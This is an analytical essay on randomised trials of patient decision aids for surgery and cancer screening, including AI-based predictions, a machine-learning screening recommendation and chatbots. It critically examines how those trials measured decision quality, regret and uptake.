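Helping patients clarify their values may change individual choices without changing how many patients choose each option. Suppose 60 of 100 patients choose surgery without an aid. If an aid leads 10 of them to switch to exercise and 10 of the other 40 to switch to surgery, uptake of surgery is still 60%, although 20 patients have changed their choice. To detect this, researchers need to ask patients what matters to them before they read the aid, then check whether choices fit those answers better in the group that used it than in the group that didn't. Asking only afterwards gives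 weaker evidence, because an aid that steers patients towards exercise may also lead them to say avoiding surgery matters most.

The clearest way to test whether a decision aid steers people's choices is to give two groups the same facts in a different order or wording. If the groups choose differently, the difference can't be due to the facts themselves.

### Average effects on surgery and screening

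The 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* combined trials that recorded which option people chose. In its results, a ratio below 1 means that people given a decision aid chose the option less often than people given usual care.

| Option | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Trials | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major elective surgery | 0.86 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 18 | 3,844 |
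| Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) screening | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 10 | 3,996 |
| Starting a new diabetes medicine | 1.65 | 1.06 to 2.56 | 4 | 447 |

A ratio of 0.86 means that if 50 of 100 people would choose surgery with usual care, 43 would choose it with an aid. In the diabetes result, more people chose treatment with an aid, so the aids did not always lead people to choose less treatment.

The surgery result has weakened as researchers have added trials. An earlier edition of the review found a ratio of 0.79 from 15 trials. Cheng, Bansback and colleagues (2023), in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, combined 42 trials with 9,938 people and found a ratio of 0.97, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.04. They rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

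The overall figure may combine effects in opposite directions. The ratio was 0.70 for back surgery (0.49 to 1.01), 1.01 for joint replacement (0.89 to 1.15), and 1.12 for operations that remove the breasts, ovaries or womb to prevent cancer (1.01 to 1.24). This is roughly what would happen if people tend to overestimate the benefits of some operations and underestimate those of others. But the differences between types of surgery could also be due to chance (p = 0.08).

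The evidence on PSA screening is mixed too. The test can find prostate cancer early, but many of the cancers it finds would never have caused trouble. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a review of 19 trials with 12,781 men, concluded that aids may have no effect on whether men are screened. Researchers have since tested AI decision support for this decision in a randomised trial.

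### Fewer scheduled operations in a Danish trial

Pedersen and colleagues tested decision aids for severe hip and knee osteoarthritis at two Danish hospital departments. They randomly assigned 20 surgeons either to use the aids or to continue their usual consultations, and analysed data from 581 of their patients. The aids were booklets with simplified statistics, patient stories and cards comparing the options. Surgeons who used them had three hours of training and went through the booklet with the patient during the consultation.

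The main outcome was decision quality. A patient counted as having made a good decision if she scored above 60% on a five-question knowledge test and received the treatment she said she preferred. She answered these questions a week after the consultation, and the researchers checked her medical records at six months to see which treatment she had received.

| Outcome | Decision aid | Usual care |
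|---|---|---|
| Good decision quality | 43% | 44% |
| Well informed | 58% | 58% |
| Received preferred treatment | 71% | 74% |
| Preferred surgery | 65% | 76% |
| Preferred non-surgical treatment | 20% | 10% |
| Scheduled for surgery at enrolment | 65% | 87% |
| Had surgery within six months | 79% | 88% |

Decision quality was almost identical, but far fewer patients in the aid group had an operation scheduled. If the aids caused that difference, they changed treatment without making patients better informed or more likely to get what they wanted. There are several reasons to doubt that they caused all of it.

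Pedersen and colleagues randomised surgeons, not patients. Some surgeons recommend operations more readily than others, and with ten surgeons in each group, a few cautious ones could end up together by luck. The usual way to estimate how much information such a trial loses is to divide the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients per surgeon and ρ is the share of the variation in treatment that comes from differences between surgeons. The median surgeon in the trial had 29 patients. If ρ were 0.1, an invented but plausible figure, the divisor would be 3.8, and the 581 patients would provide about as much information as 153 patients randomised individually. The researchers allowed for this in their analysis, and the difference in scheduled surgery was still statistically significant. The difference in surgery received was not (p = 0.08).

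The analysis could not correct for how patients entered the trial. Surgeons enrolled their own patients, knowing whether they themselves were in the aid group or the usual care group. A surgeon with a new booklet to discuss might have been more inclined to enrol patients for whom exercise was a realistic option, while a surgeon without one might have enrolled patients who clearly needed an operation. There is some sign of this among knee patients, whose median rating of their own health was 65 out of 100 in the aid group and 50 in the usual care group, so the aid group may have needed surgery less. Among hip patients, the median was 50 in both groups.

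It is also unclear whether surgeons scheduled the operations before or after using the aid. Pedersen and colleagues report scheduled surgery both among the patients' characteristics at enrolment and among the exploratory outcomes, which they added after planning the trial. If a surgeon scheduled an operation before opening the booklet, the booklet could not have caused it. The researchers say that the differences in surgery may not directly reflect the aids' impact.

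The gap also shrank from 22 percentage points to 9 within six months, because many patients in the aid group had surgery later. Some may have used the time to try exercise or think about the decision, which could be valuable even if they still had the operation. If the aids affected treatment at all, they probably did so partly by delaying surgery rather than preventing it.

If the aids did have an effect, the knowledge results don't suggest that it came from correcting patients' beliefs, although a five-question test could miss a belief that mattered. The aids could have helped patients clarify their values. Patients in the aid group rated avoiding surgery as slightly more important (3.7, compared with 3.1, on a scale from 0 to 10), but this difference could be due to chance. The aids could also have steered patients toward one option, and the decision quality score could not have detected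 this. If a booklet makes surgery sound worse, a patient may come to prefer exercise and then receive it, and the researchers would record that the treatment matched the patient's preference.

The aids may have made it easier for patients who didn't want surgery to avoid it, a possible benefit that the overall score doesn't show. In the usual care group, most of the patients who preferred non-surgical treatment had surgery within six months anyway (7% of all patients had surgery despite this preference, and 2% did not). In the aid group, slightly fewer than half did (9% had surgery and 11% did not). However, the numbers are small, and the patients who had surgery may have changed their minds.

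### Screening trials in which informed choice rose

Two Australian trials provide better evidence about beliefs because the researchers measured knowledge, attitudes and either behaviour or intentions separately. Like the measure described earlier, their measure of informed choice combined all three, so a woman who understands a test, dislikes the idea of having it and declines counts as having made an informed choice.

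*A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening* (Smith, Trevena and colleagues, 2010) studied 572 adults aged 55 to 64 with little formal education. Everyone received a kit by post for a faecal occult blood test, which checks a stool sample for hidden blood. One group also received a decision aid, a booklet and DVD with figures on outcomes for people who do and don't take the test. The other group received the national programme's standard leaflet. In the decision aid group, 34% made an informed choice, compared with 12% in the leaflet group, but fewer completed the test (59% compared with 75%).

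Hersch, Barratt and colleagues (2015), in *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*, randomly assigned 879 women aged 48 to 50 to one of two aids about breast screening. Both covered deaths prevented and false alarms, but only one explained overdetection, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Women given this explanation were more likely to make an informed choice (24%, compared with 15%) and less likely to intend to be screened (74%, compared with 87%).

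The obvious explanation is that both aids corrected an overly favourable view of screening. In the bowel trial, the average knowledge score rose from 4.1 to 6.5 out of 12, and the share of people with favourable attitudes fell by 14 percentage points, almost as much as test completion did. The breast screening trial is stronger evidence, because its two aids differed only in whether they covered overdetection, which many women had never heard of.

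Even with the aid, two thirds of the people in the bowel trial did not make an informed choice. Some of those who skipped the test may have done so because the booklet confused or frightened them. It would help to know how many people understood the test and thought well of it but still did not complete it. *How information about overdetection changes breast cancer screening decisions* uses a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the information's effect on intention in the breast trial passed through intermediate factors. This can make one explanation more plausible than another, but the researchers randomised only the information, so another factor could still explain the link between, say, a woman's attitude and her intention.

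The change in intentions also had little effect on what women did. According to *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening*, 55.1% of the women who had read about overdetection went for screening within two years, compared with 56.0% of the comparison group. The women who had read about it still understood screening better. Perhaps some changed their minds when an invitation arrived or a doctor encouraged them. But intentions were a poor guide to attendance in both groups, since 87% of the comparison group had said they would go.

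Three European trials also suggest that informing women about mammography has little effect on attendance. *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice* compared an interactive website with a standard online brochure in Italy. *Effect of information about the benefits and harms of mammography* compared a decision aid in Spain with a leaflet that recommended screening and mentioned no harms. *Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate* (Bourmaud, Soler-Michel and colleagues, 2016) compared a 12-page decision aid with the usual leaflet, each sent to French women with their screening invitations.

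| Country | Informed choice, with the aid and without | Screening, with the aid and without |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 43.9% and 36.9% | 84% and 83% attended |
| Spain | About 25% and 0.5% | Similar intentions, about four in five |
| France | Not measured | 40.3% and 42.1% attended |

In the Spanish study, only one of 197 women in the comparison group made an informed choice. Most women who planned to go for screening apparently didn't know about its harms, and most who learned about them still planned to go.

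The French trial is by far the largest, with 15,844 women in its analysis, and its small difference in attendance was statistically significant (p = 0.02). But the researchers excluded women who had a mammogram before the invitation could reach them, 115 in the aid group and only 41 in the other. If we count all of them as having attended, the rates become 41.1% and 42.4%, and the difference is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09).

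Bourmaud and colleagues interpret the lower attendance as a sign that the leaflet succeeded in informing women's decisions, but they can't know this because they did not measure knowledge or preferences. Attendance seemed to fall most among women in lower-income households. The researchers acknowledge that some of these women may have found the leaflet hard to understand, in which case their lower attendance would reflect the leaflet's failure to inform them.

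### Putting regret rates in a decision aid

A decision aid usually describes medical results, but it could also describe how patients later felt about their choice. *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making* (Speck, Neuman and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 184 healthy women at an American university, whose average age was 22. They imagined facing the same choice as Selby and colleagues' fictional breast cancer patient, between a lumpectomy (the smaller operation, normally followed by radiotherapy) and a mastectomy (removal of the whole breast).

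In the group that read a standard aid, 77% chose lumpectomy, compared with 91% in the group that read a version with added information about regret. Speck and colleagues describe the difference as a threefold increase in the odds, which is correct (80 to 8, compared with 74 to 22) but sounds larger than a rise of 14 percentage points.

The change cannot be attributed to the regret rates alone, because the new version also warned that a woman who can't cope with losing her breast may regret a mastectomy, especially if she learns that a similar woman chose lumpectomy and stayed free of cancer. When the volunteers listed what had influenced them, 18 cited this warning and 14 cited the statement that 24.1% of women who chose mastectomy had regretted it. None of the five passages they cited most often was a comparable warning or statistic about regretting lumpectomy.

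Speck and colleagues cite regret rates of 24.1% and 11.4% from two earlier studies and describe both as rates for mastectomy. To compare operations, a reader needs the rate for each one. If, for example, 24% of women regretted a mastectomy and 20% regretted a lumpectomy, giving only the first figure would steer readers by making mastectomy sound much worse than it was, even if the figure was accurate.

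Regret rates for both operations would be fairer, but they could still mislead. Suppose that half of the women who have a mastectomy strongly want to avoid radiotherapy, and 5% of them regret the operation. If 43% of the other half regret it, the overall rate is 24%. A woman who strongly wants to avoid radiotherapy would take 24% as her own risk of regret, which is nearly five times her actual risk.

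An aid that reports past patients' regret also changes what new patients choose and expect, so later regret rates would partly reflect the aid rather than the operation. A woman who has a mastectomy despite the aid's warning about regret might blame herself more if she is unhappy with the result, which would raise the regret rate in the next edition and make the warning stronger. Or the warning might deter everyone except the women who were surest about mastectomy, which would lower the rate.

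The problem is worse if researchers judge the aid by its effect on regret. An aid could reduce average regret by pushing everyone towards the option with the lower regret rate, including patients whom the other option would have suited better. Speck and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with real patients and measuring their regret afterwards. That would show whether the regret information lowers regret, but the researchers would also need to know whether each woman's operation matched what she had wanted before she read the information.

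Their main argument is still reasonable. Patients care about regret, and many who regret a treatment say they wish they had known more about the alternatives or side effects. An aid could help by explaining why some women regretted each operation. A patient could then consider whether those reasons apply to her, which she can't do if she is told only what percentage of women regretted it.

### Why fear of regret can favour doing nothing

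Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by not acting. In an experiment that Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990, people imagined a vaccine against a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children. Many would refuse the vaccine even if its side effects killed fewer children than the disease. Similarly, the parents in Howard's vaccination example expected more regret if the vaccine caused the harm.

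Anticipated regret could explain part of this bias. As in the earlier regret theory example, a patient who puts off surgery never learns how it would have gone. If her knee gets worse, she may also attribute the decline to the disease rather than to her decision to wait, whereas if an operation goes badly, she can trace the result to her decision to have it.

Suppose that surgery leaves 2% of patients with a serious problem and that waiting leaves 3% with an equally serious one. The problem itself costs 50 points of wellbeing. If regret costs another 40 points after surgery but only 5 after waiting, the average losses are

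surgery: 0.02 × (50 + 40) = 1.80

waiting: 0.03 × (50 + 5) = 1.65.

A patient who wants to minimise this total will wait, although waiting is more likely to harm her. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on whether her forecast is right. If the regret would be that much worse, she has some reason to avoid it. But people tend to overestimate their future regret, and when they look back over longer periods, they more often mention regretting things they didn't do than things they did.

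Fear of regret can also push people to act. Someone offered a cancer test may expect to blame herself if she declines it and later develops the disease, particularly if everyone she knows takes the test. Declining may then feel like the unusual choice that she would have to justify.

To compare regret between options, researchers need to ask about each one. If they ask about only one, they can miss an effect of the decision aid. In *Impact of a decision aid about stratified ovarian cancer risk-management*, Meisel, Freeman and colleagues (2017) asked 1,031 women about a programme that would use genetic tests to decide who should have ovarian screening. Both questions on anticipated regret were about not taking part. A woman who feared that a genetic result would lead her to have an unnecessary operation had no way to report that she might regret joining.

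Telling people about harms doesn't necessarily make them anticipate more regret. In the Spanish trial, anticipated regret was similar in the two groups, even though women in one group knew far more about overdiagnosis. Language models can show omission bias too, so patients may encounter it in the advice they receive.

### Whether an aid should favour one option

The fall in test completion in the bowel trial started a dispute about what decision aids are for. In *Decision aids and uptake of screening*, Bekker (2010) warned that accepting informed choice initiatives uncritically could do more harm than good. Bekker thinks decision aids are appropriate when the evidence doesn't favour one option, the choice depends mainly on patients' preferences, or the options carry serious risks. Bowel screening reduces deaths, so Bekker proposed a policy of "informed uptake", which would explain benefits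 and risks clearly but in a way that encourages people to take the test.

Lower uptake could lead to more deaths from bowel cancer. *A decision aid to support informed choice about bowel cancer screening*, a commentary on the trial, cites evidence that regular testing reduces deaths from the disease by up to 27% among people who use it. If 20 in 1,000 people would otherwise die of bowel cancer, regular testing would prevent about 5.4 deaths per 1,000 people tested. If an aid permanently deterred 160 of every 1,000 people from testing, as the 16-point fall might suggest, about one more person per 1,000 would die of the disease (0.16 × 5.4 = 0.9). This is an upper estimate because skipping one test is less serious than never being tested.

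The argument for a neutral aid is that people care about more than their risk of dying from one disease. Someone may reasonably decide that a small reduction in risk isn't worth repeated tests, false alarms and follow-up examinations. Bekker infers from the trial's low conflict scores that people don't find the choice difficult. But only 12% of those given standard information made an informed choice, so many may have found it easy because they didn't know there was anything to weigh up.

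According to Eibich and Goldzahl, in *Health information provision, health knowledge and health behaviours*, breast screening invitation letters in the late 1990s emphasised the benefits to convince women to attend. More than a decade later, evidence about overdiagnosis led programmes to favour balanced information. Bourmaud and colleagues support this change even though they believe their own balanced leaflet reduced attendance.

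The people receiving the information want different things. In *Women's views on overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, many women thought it important to consider overdiagnosis and make an informed choice, but many also wanted encouragement to attend screening. Gabel, Kirkegaard and colleagues (2018) report in *Developing a Self-Administered Decision Aid for Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Colorectal Cancer Screening* that some people with less education want a clear recommendation, while others want detailed information.

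An open recommendation seems easier to defend than a hidden one. If a booklet states that the health service recommends the test, explains why, and gives the figures for both options, a reader can decide how much weight to give the advice. If the designers have instead arranged the facts to raise uptake without telling her, she can't allow for it. Some of Bekker's suggestions avoid this problem. For example, adding disposable gloves to the test kit would help people who find the test unpleasant without changing what they believe about it.

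There is much less reason for an aid to favour one option in a preference-sensitive decision such as knee surgery, because a general recommendation would be wrong for many of the patients who read it.

### Whether an aid can be neutral

Even designers who want a neutral aid have to decide what to include, how much space to give it and what to put first. Bekker suspects that aids may devote so much space to the risks of screening that people give too little weight to preventing the disease. Thinking hard about an unpleasant test might also put some people off it, however fairly the aid describes it.

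In the trial by Hersch and colleagues, both decision aids gave evidence-based information, but the proportion of women who intended to be screened was 13 percentage points lower with the aid that included information about overdetection. No version of the aid could have avoided influencing women, but the one without this information was worse because it left out a harm that many of them would want to know about.

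Length alone may matter less than Bekker fears. Meisel and colleagues compared five-page and eight-page versions of their ovarian screening aid and found no significant difference in knowledge or willingness to take part. However, the choice was hypothetical, and the longer version added detail in general, not just about harms.

Designers can avoid the most obvious sources of bias by giving the risks of both options per 100 people over the same number of years, describing benefits and harms in equal detail, and reporting regret for both options or neither. They can also test for remaining bias. If half of the readers see surgery first and half see exercise first, and 10% more choose whichever option came first, the designers know that order is affecting choices and roughly by how much. Showing the two orders equally often would stop the aid from favouring either option on average, but the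 order would still influence individual readers.

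## Randomised trials of AI decision support

A personal forecast of how a patient's knee will do, or a message naming the choice she will probably make, is a much stronger influence than the order in which a booklet lists two options. Researchers have tested forecasts, recommendations and chatbots in randomised trials. Two of these trials reported regret, and in both, patients offered AI decision support had less of it. But those patients also had healthier knees in one trial and mostly reassuring test results in the other, and either could lower regret regardless of how well the patients had decided.

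### Personal predictions for knee replacement

*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* reports a trial of 201 patients with advanced knee osteoarthritis at a clinic in Austin, Texas. Both groups received educational material. Patients in the AI group also did a preference exercise and received a report estimating their chance of improving after a knee replacement and their risk of complications. Patient and surgeon both read the report before discussing treatment.

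The model behind the report was trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients who had the operation. Given one patient who improved and one who didn't, it would assign the higher chance of improvement to the one who improved about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it predicts only the results of surgery, so a patient with an 80% chance of improving after an operation still doesn't know how that compares with her chance of improving with exercise.

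The knee score in the table comes from a questionnaire about stiffness, pain and function. It runs from 0 (total disability) to 100 (perfect knee health).

| Outcome | AI group | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict after the consultation | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Regret at 3 months | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| Regret at 6 to 9 months | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Knee score at the start | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Knee score at 3 months | 51.4 | 48.3 |
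| Knee score at 6 to 9 months | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Had a knee replacement | 25 of 101 | 15 of 100 |
| Treatment matched preference | 91% | 76% |

The difference in regret at three months could easily be due to chance. At six to nine months it was 9.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4), far more than the average reduction of 1.23 points with conventional decision aids. The researchers compared 13 outcomes, which makes a false positive more likely. They report in one part of the paper that they corrected for this, and in another that they did not. The regret result is only just significant under the correction they name, with a p-value of 0.0051 against a threshold of 0.0056.

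Decisional conflict after the consultation was close to zero in both groups, but average regret in the education group later reached 27.2, more than twice the average in Becerra-Perez and colleagues' study of primary care patients.

### Better knees as an explanation for less regret

In this trial, the groups had similar regret and knee health at three months but differed on both at six to nine months. A woman whose knee has improved has good reason to say that her decision was right and did not harm her, however she made it.

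The relationship between knee health and regret would not have to be strong to produce the whole gap. The 22-point difference in knee scores is about 1.25 standard deviations, and regret scores had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Suppose that knee health has the same correlation with regret (−0.31) as bowel function had among the men who received radiotherapy. Better knees alone would then lower average regret by

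1.25 × 0.31 × 22 = 8.5 points,

which is nearly all of the 9.0 points. The correlation comes from patients with a different disease, so this is only a rough estimate. The researchers could check it by comparing regret between patients in the two groups whose knees were equally good, but they do not report doing so.

The software might still deserve credit for the lower regret if it improved patients' knees by helping them choose better treatments. The most obvious way would be through surgery, because about ten more patients per hundred had a knee replacement in the AI group. In *Determinants of pain, functional limitations and health-related quality of life*, which followed 138 patients, scores for pain and function rose by 30 to 33 points in the six months after the operation. If each additional operation in the Austin trial added 33 points, the group average would rise by

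0.098 × 33 = 3.2 points.

To explain the whole difference, each additional operation would have to add nearly 230 points to a score that can't go above 100.

Even if the predictions also directed surgery to the patients who would benefit most, this couldn't explain the difference either. If all 25 patients who had surgery in the AI group went from the average starting score to a perfect 100, and surgery did nothing for the 15 in the other group, the group averages would differ by at most 0.248 × 62.1 = 15.4 points.

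Much of the difference must therefore come from patients who did not have surgery. The researchers say that patients in the AI group had very similar outcomes with and without an operation, which implies that about 76 people gained roughly 30 points without one, about as much as a knee replacement usually adds. *Platelet-Rich Plasma for Knee Osteoarthritis and Patient-Reported Outcomes* found that scores on the same questionnaire rose by about 8 points in the six months after an injection, and by about 5 points among patients with the most severe arthritis. The patients in that study started with better knees, so they had less room to improve.

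The researchers suggest that the software made patients more engaged, gave them more realistic expectations and helped them keep to their treatment plans. Both groups could use the clinic's exercise, weight management and other support, so some patients could have improved a lot without surgery, but it would be surprising if one report had made these services so much more effective.

The trial's open-label design is another possible explanation. Patients, surgeons and researchers all knew who had received the full software, and patients rated their own knees, sometimes in person or by telephone. Both Kevin Bozic, one of the two surgeons, and the paper's first author had helped to develop the software. They declare no personal financial interest, but their university has a royalty agreement with the company that supplies it. Surgeons who believed in the software may have given the AI group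 more encouragement, and patients who felt they had received something special may have rated their knees more generously. A measure such as walking speed, recorded by someone who didn't know each patient's group, would have helped to rule out these effects.

The preference exercise, which the education group did not do, may also have affected the results. It included questions about whether patients knew enough about the risks and benefits, knew what mattered most to them and could make the right decision. The DCS includes similar questions, so the AI group had recently practised answering them.

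The trial's main outcome, a score from five questions about the consultation, has a similar weakness. The questions covered things such as whether the clinician had offered a choice and discussed the patient's preferences. The AI group scored 84.4 out of 100 and the education group 71.4, which may well reflect a fuller conversation. But the researchers left out the knowledge section of the same questionnaire because its items concentrated on surgery and would have added to the patients' workload. We therefore don't know whether the AI group understood their options better.

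*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier, smaller trial of the software, which the same clinic ran with 129 patients between 2019 and 2020. After four to six months, knee scores had improved by 4.9 points more with the software, or by 6.4 points more when the researchers adjusted for surgery. So in this trial, too, additional operations did not account for the benefit. But the 4.9-point difference was less than a quarter of the 22-point difference in the later trial, and the researchers did not measure regret or conflict.

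The 2025 paper also describes a trial by another team, who gave patients considering knee replacement an online aid and gave their surgeons a report with individual predictions. That trial found no clear effect on regret. The Austin trial therefore needs to be repeated at another hospital, with assessors who don't know which patients used the software.

A second hospital has tried the software, though not in a randomised trial. Bozic, Tsevat and colleagues (2024) interviewed patients and staff at a clinic in San Antonio for *Incorporating Patient-Reported Outcomes into Shared Decision Making with Patients with Osteoarthritis*. Patients said the report helped them ask questions and take part in planning their treatment. But clinicians had a limited understanding of the algorithm, which made its predictions hard to discuss with patients.

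### A recommendation about prostate screening

In *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested software that recommends an option rather than only making predictions. At a Taiwanese hospital in 2017 and 2018, they recruited men aged 50 or over who had never had a PSA test.

The researchers first collected data from 507 men. Each man watched a video about the benefits and harms of screening, discussed it with a member of staff, rated what mattered to him and said whether he wanted the test. The researchers then trained a model to predict each man's answer from his age, education, marital status, symptoms, values and other information.

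Another 380 men joined the trial, and the researchers analysed 367 after excluding those whose answers looked careless. Both groups went through the same steps. The AI group then saw a screen that began "Your most likely choice is" and gave one of two options: accepting screening immediately, or reconsidering or refusing it. Staff described this as a second opinion based on the choices of similar patients.

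The model therefore predicted what a man would choose, not what would benefit him. These can differ if many men choose for poor reasons. Suppose anxious men in the first group usually accepted the test because they wrongly believed a normal result rules out cancer. The model would learn that anxious men accept, and the software would give the next anxious man a personal recommendation to take the test, based on the earlier men's mistake. The researchers recorded each man's answer on the spot, so the training data did not show who later benefited from screening or had unnecessary treatment.

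### What changed on the Decisional Conflict Scale

Average decisional conflict was 5.9 points lower in the AI group on the usual 0-to-100 scale. Lin and colleagues interpret this as better decision quality, but their results for individual items suggest a narrower interpretation. The table shows subscale scores calculated from the published item averages.

| Subscale | With recommendation | Without it | Difference |
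|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 54.7 | 55.5 | −0.8 |
| Values clarity | 55.8 | 57.6 | −1.8 |
| Support | 46.9 | 53.3 | −6.4 |
| Uncertainty | 45.8 | 58.9 | −13.1 |
| Effective decision | 45.2 | 52.1 | −6.9 |
| Total | 49.4 | 55.3 | −5.9 |

The six items about being informed and having clear values account for only about 8% of the fall in the total, and none of them improved significantly. The largest improvements were in having enough advice, feeling sure what to choose and finding the decision easy. In the last subscale, only satisfaction with the decision clearly improved. The AI group was not significantly more likely to agree that they had made an informed choice or that their decision reflected what was important to them. Their answers about choosing without pressure were slightly worse than the other group's, but this could be due to chance.

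This is roughly what we would expect if the recommendation mainly reassured the men. Both groups had received the same information and done the same values exercise, and a prediction of a man's choice adds no facts about screening. The trial can't show that reassurance was the only effect, because the researchers did not test whether the men's choices matched their values. All the men took a three-question knowledge test, but they took it before the recommendation, and the paper doesn't report the results.

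The AI group also reported greater satisfaction. On an item about whether they had received enough information, they averaged 1.75, compared with 3.21 in the other group, with lower scores meaning more satisfaction. This difference is very large given that both groups had received the same information, and it barely appears on the informed subscale of the DCS. Men who liked the recommendation may have rated everything about the session more favourably. The AI group also reported much less worry, although total anxiety scores were similar in the two groups.

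Even with the recommendation, average conflict was well above 37.5, the score O'Connor associates with delay or feeling unsure. This assumes the researchers scored each item from 0 to 4, as they report. If they used the older 1-to-5 version, the totals would be about 24 and 30, with the same difference between them.

Lin and colleagues list decision regret as a secondary objective but report no regret scores and describe no follow-up. The men completed all their questionnaires before making a final choice, so their answers could not measure regret about it.

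### Whether the recommendation steered men

Lin and colleagues conclude that the recommendation strongly influenced what men chose. Of the 67 men who received an "accept" recommendation, 34 accepted screening (50.7%), compared with 44 of the 182 men in the control group (24.2%). Of the 118 who received a "not now" recommendation, 21 accepted (17.8%).

This comparison is flawed because the software recommended acceptance to men who already seemed likely to accept, not to men chosen at random. They might have accepted more often than the average man in the control group even if the software had shown them nothing.

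A fairer comparison includes everyone in both groups. In the AI group, 55 of 185 men (29.7%) accepted, 5.6 percentage points more than in the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5 points fewer to 14.6 points more, so the trial does not show that the software changed overall uptake.

The recommendations could still have influenced individual men's choices, because the effects of "accept" and "not now" could have cancelled each other out in the total. To find out, we would need to know how men with the same characteristics as those who received each recommendation would have chosen in the control group. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike.

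| Acceptance without advice, likely accepters | Acceptance without advice, other men | Effect of "accept" advice | Effect of "not now" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 24% | 27 points more | 6 points fewer |
| 35% | 18% | 16 points more | No change |
| 51% | 9% | No change | 9 points more |

All three possibilities fit the control group's overall acceptance of 24.2%. The paper's comparison assumes the first, but that would mean the model could not predict men's choices at all. In the third, "accept" advice has no effect, and "not now" advice makes men more likely to accept, perhaps because some of them resent it. The researchers had collected the same inputs from the control group, so they could have calculated the software's recommendation for each man without showing it to him.

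The model also seems to have predicted choices much less well in the trial than in development, when it identified 69% of the men who wanted the test and 97% of those who did not. In the trial, the recommendation matched the final choice for 131 of 185 men (71%). Recommending "not now" to everyone would have matched for 130. If the advice had strongly influenced the men, it should have brought their choices closer to the recommendations. It may have influenced some men while the model predicted poorly for others, but the 71% match is weak evidence of a strong influence.

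Part of the 5.6-point difference could also have existed before anyone saw a recommendation, because the groups may not have been alike. The AI group had somewhat worse urinary symptoms, which were more common among men who accepted screening in the first stage. The paper's table of men's main concerns also seems to have its columns swapped, since 46 men are 25.27% of 182, not of 185. If so, the concern that men who accepted screening had most often ranked first was also more common in the AI group.

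### Chatbots before and after a consultation

Unlike these systems, a chatbot lets patients ask whatever they like. In *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026) randomly assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or other urinary symptoms to use ChatGPT-4o before their first specialist appointment, after it, or not at all. Decisional conflict was low in all three groups and did not differ significantly between them, either immediately or three months later. Understanding of the diagnosis and satisfaction with the visit were also similar.

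These results don't rule out a useful effect. With about 42 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 18 points on the DCS, the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 11 points. Low scores also left little room for improvement, as in the Dutch breast reconstruction trial. Most patients may already have felt sufficiently sure about their decision after talking to a specialist.

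The chatbot's answers may have been too difficult for some patients, since they averaged a US 11th to 12th grade reading level. But patients apparently found it worth using again, because those whom the researchers had asked to try it were more likely to use a chatbot at home three months later. If chatbots influence later decisions, a questionnaire about one appointment could miss much of the effect.

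Early results from 51 patients with hip or knee osteoarthritis in a Californian trial were more encouraging (Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues, 2026, *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*). Before seeing a surgeon, one group used a chatbot that tailored its explanations to their goals. These patients scored better on the values clarity subscale, with 8.3 compared with 22.6 in the other group. Unlike the Taiwanese recommendation, this chatbot may have helped people work out what they wanted.

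The evidence is still limited. The difference on one subscale of the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS) was only just significant (p = 0.041), as were the differences on three other parts of the questionnaire. Because the DCS has 16 items and five subscales, a few results like these could arise by chance. UC Davis' *Conversations in Health Literacy Using AI Technology for Osteoarthritis Patients* describes a plan to recruit 100 patients and measure conflict and anxiety for six months, but does not list regret as an outcome.

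Other researchers have tested chatbots mainly as a source of comfort. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Shanghai in which AI-assisted communication reduced anxiety among men preparing for prostate cancer surgery. Lower anxiety is a real benefit, but it is weak evidence about the quality of a decision when the patient is already preparing for the operation.

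*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, notes that answers rated higher for empathy were sometimes further from the scientific consensus and potentially more harmful. A patient might therefore report less decisional conflict after a kind but wrong answer than after a correct one delivered bluntly.

### A chatbot for genetic testing

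The largest difference in regret comes from the smallest trial. Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues (2026), in *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, studied cancer survivors for whom national guidelines recommended genetic testing. They assigned 15 survivors to "Alex", a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that drew its answers from material checked by clinical experts. Fourteen created an account, and 13 went on to decide about testing. A comparison group of 13 others received a letter recommending an appointment with a genetic counsellor.

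| Outcome | Chatbot | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at 6 months | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Decisional conflict at 6 months | 33.4 | 53.3 |
| Had the genetic test | 11 of 15 | 1 of 13 |
| Knowledge score (0 to 10) | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Better knowledge can't explain much of the difference in regret, because the two groups knew about equally little. The chatbot group's average knowledge score was only 4 out of 10, so it is hard to share the researchers' confidence that even the people who declined testing had enough information.

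Testing is a more likely explanation. Patients could request a testing kit through the chatbot and receive it by post, while those in the letter group had to arrange an appointment first. None of the 11 people tested in the chatbot group learned that they had a harmful variant. Seven tested negative and four had variants of uncertain significance, so doctors don't know whether the variants raise the risk of cancer. Tundealao and colleagues acknowledge that these generally reassuring results probably contributed to the lower conflict and regret.

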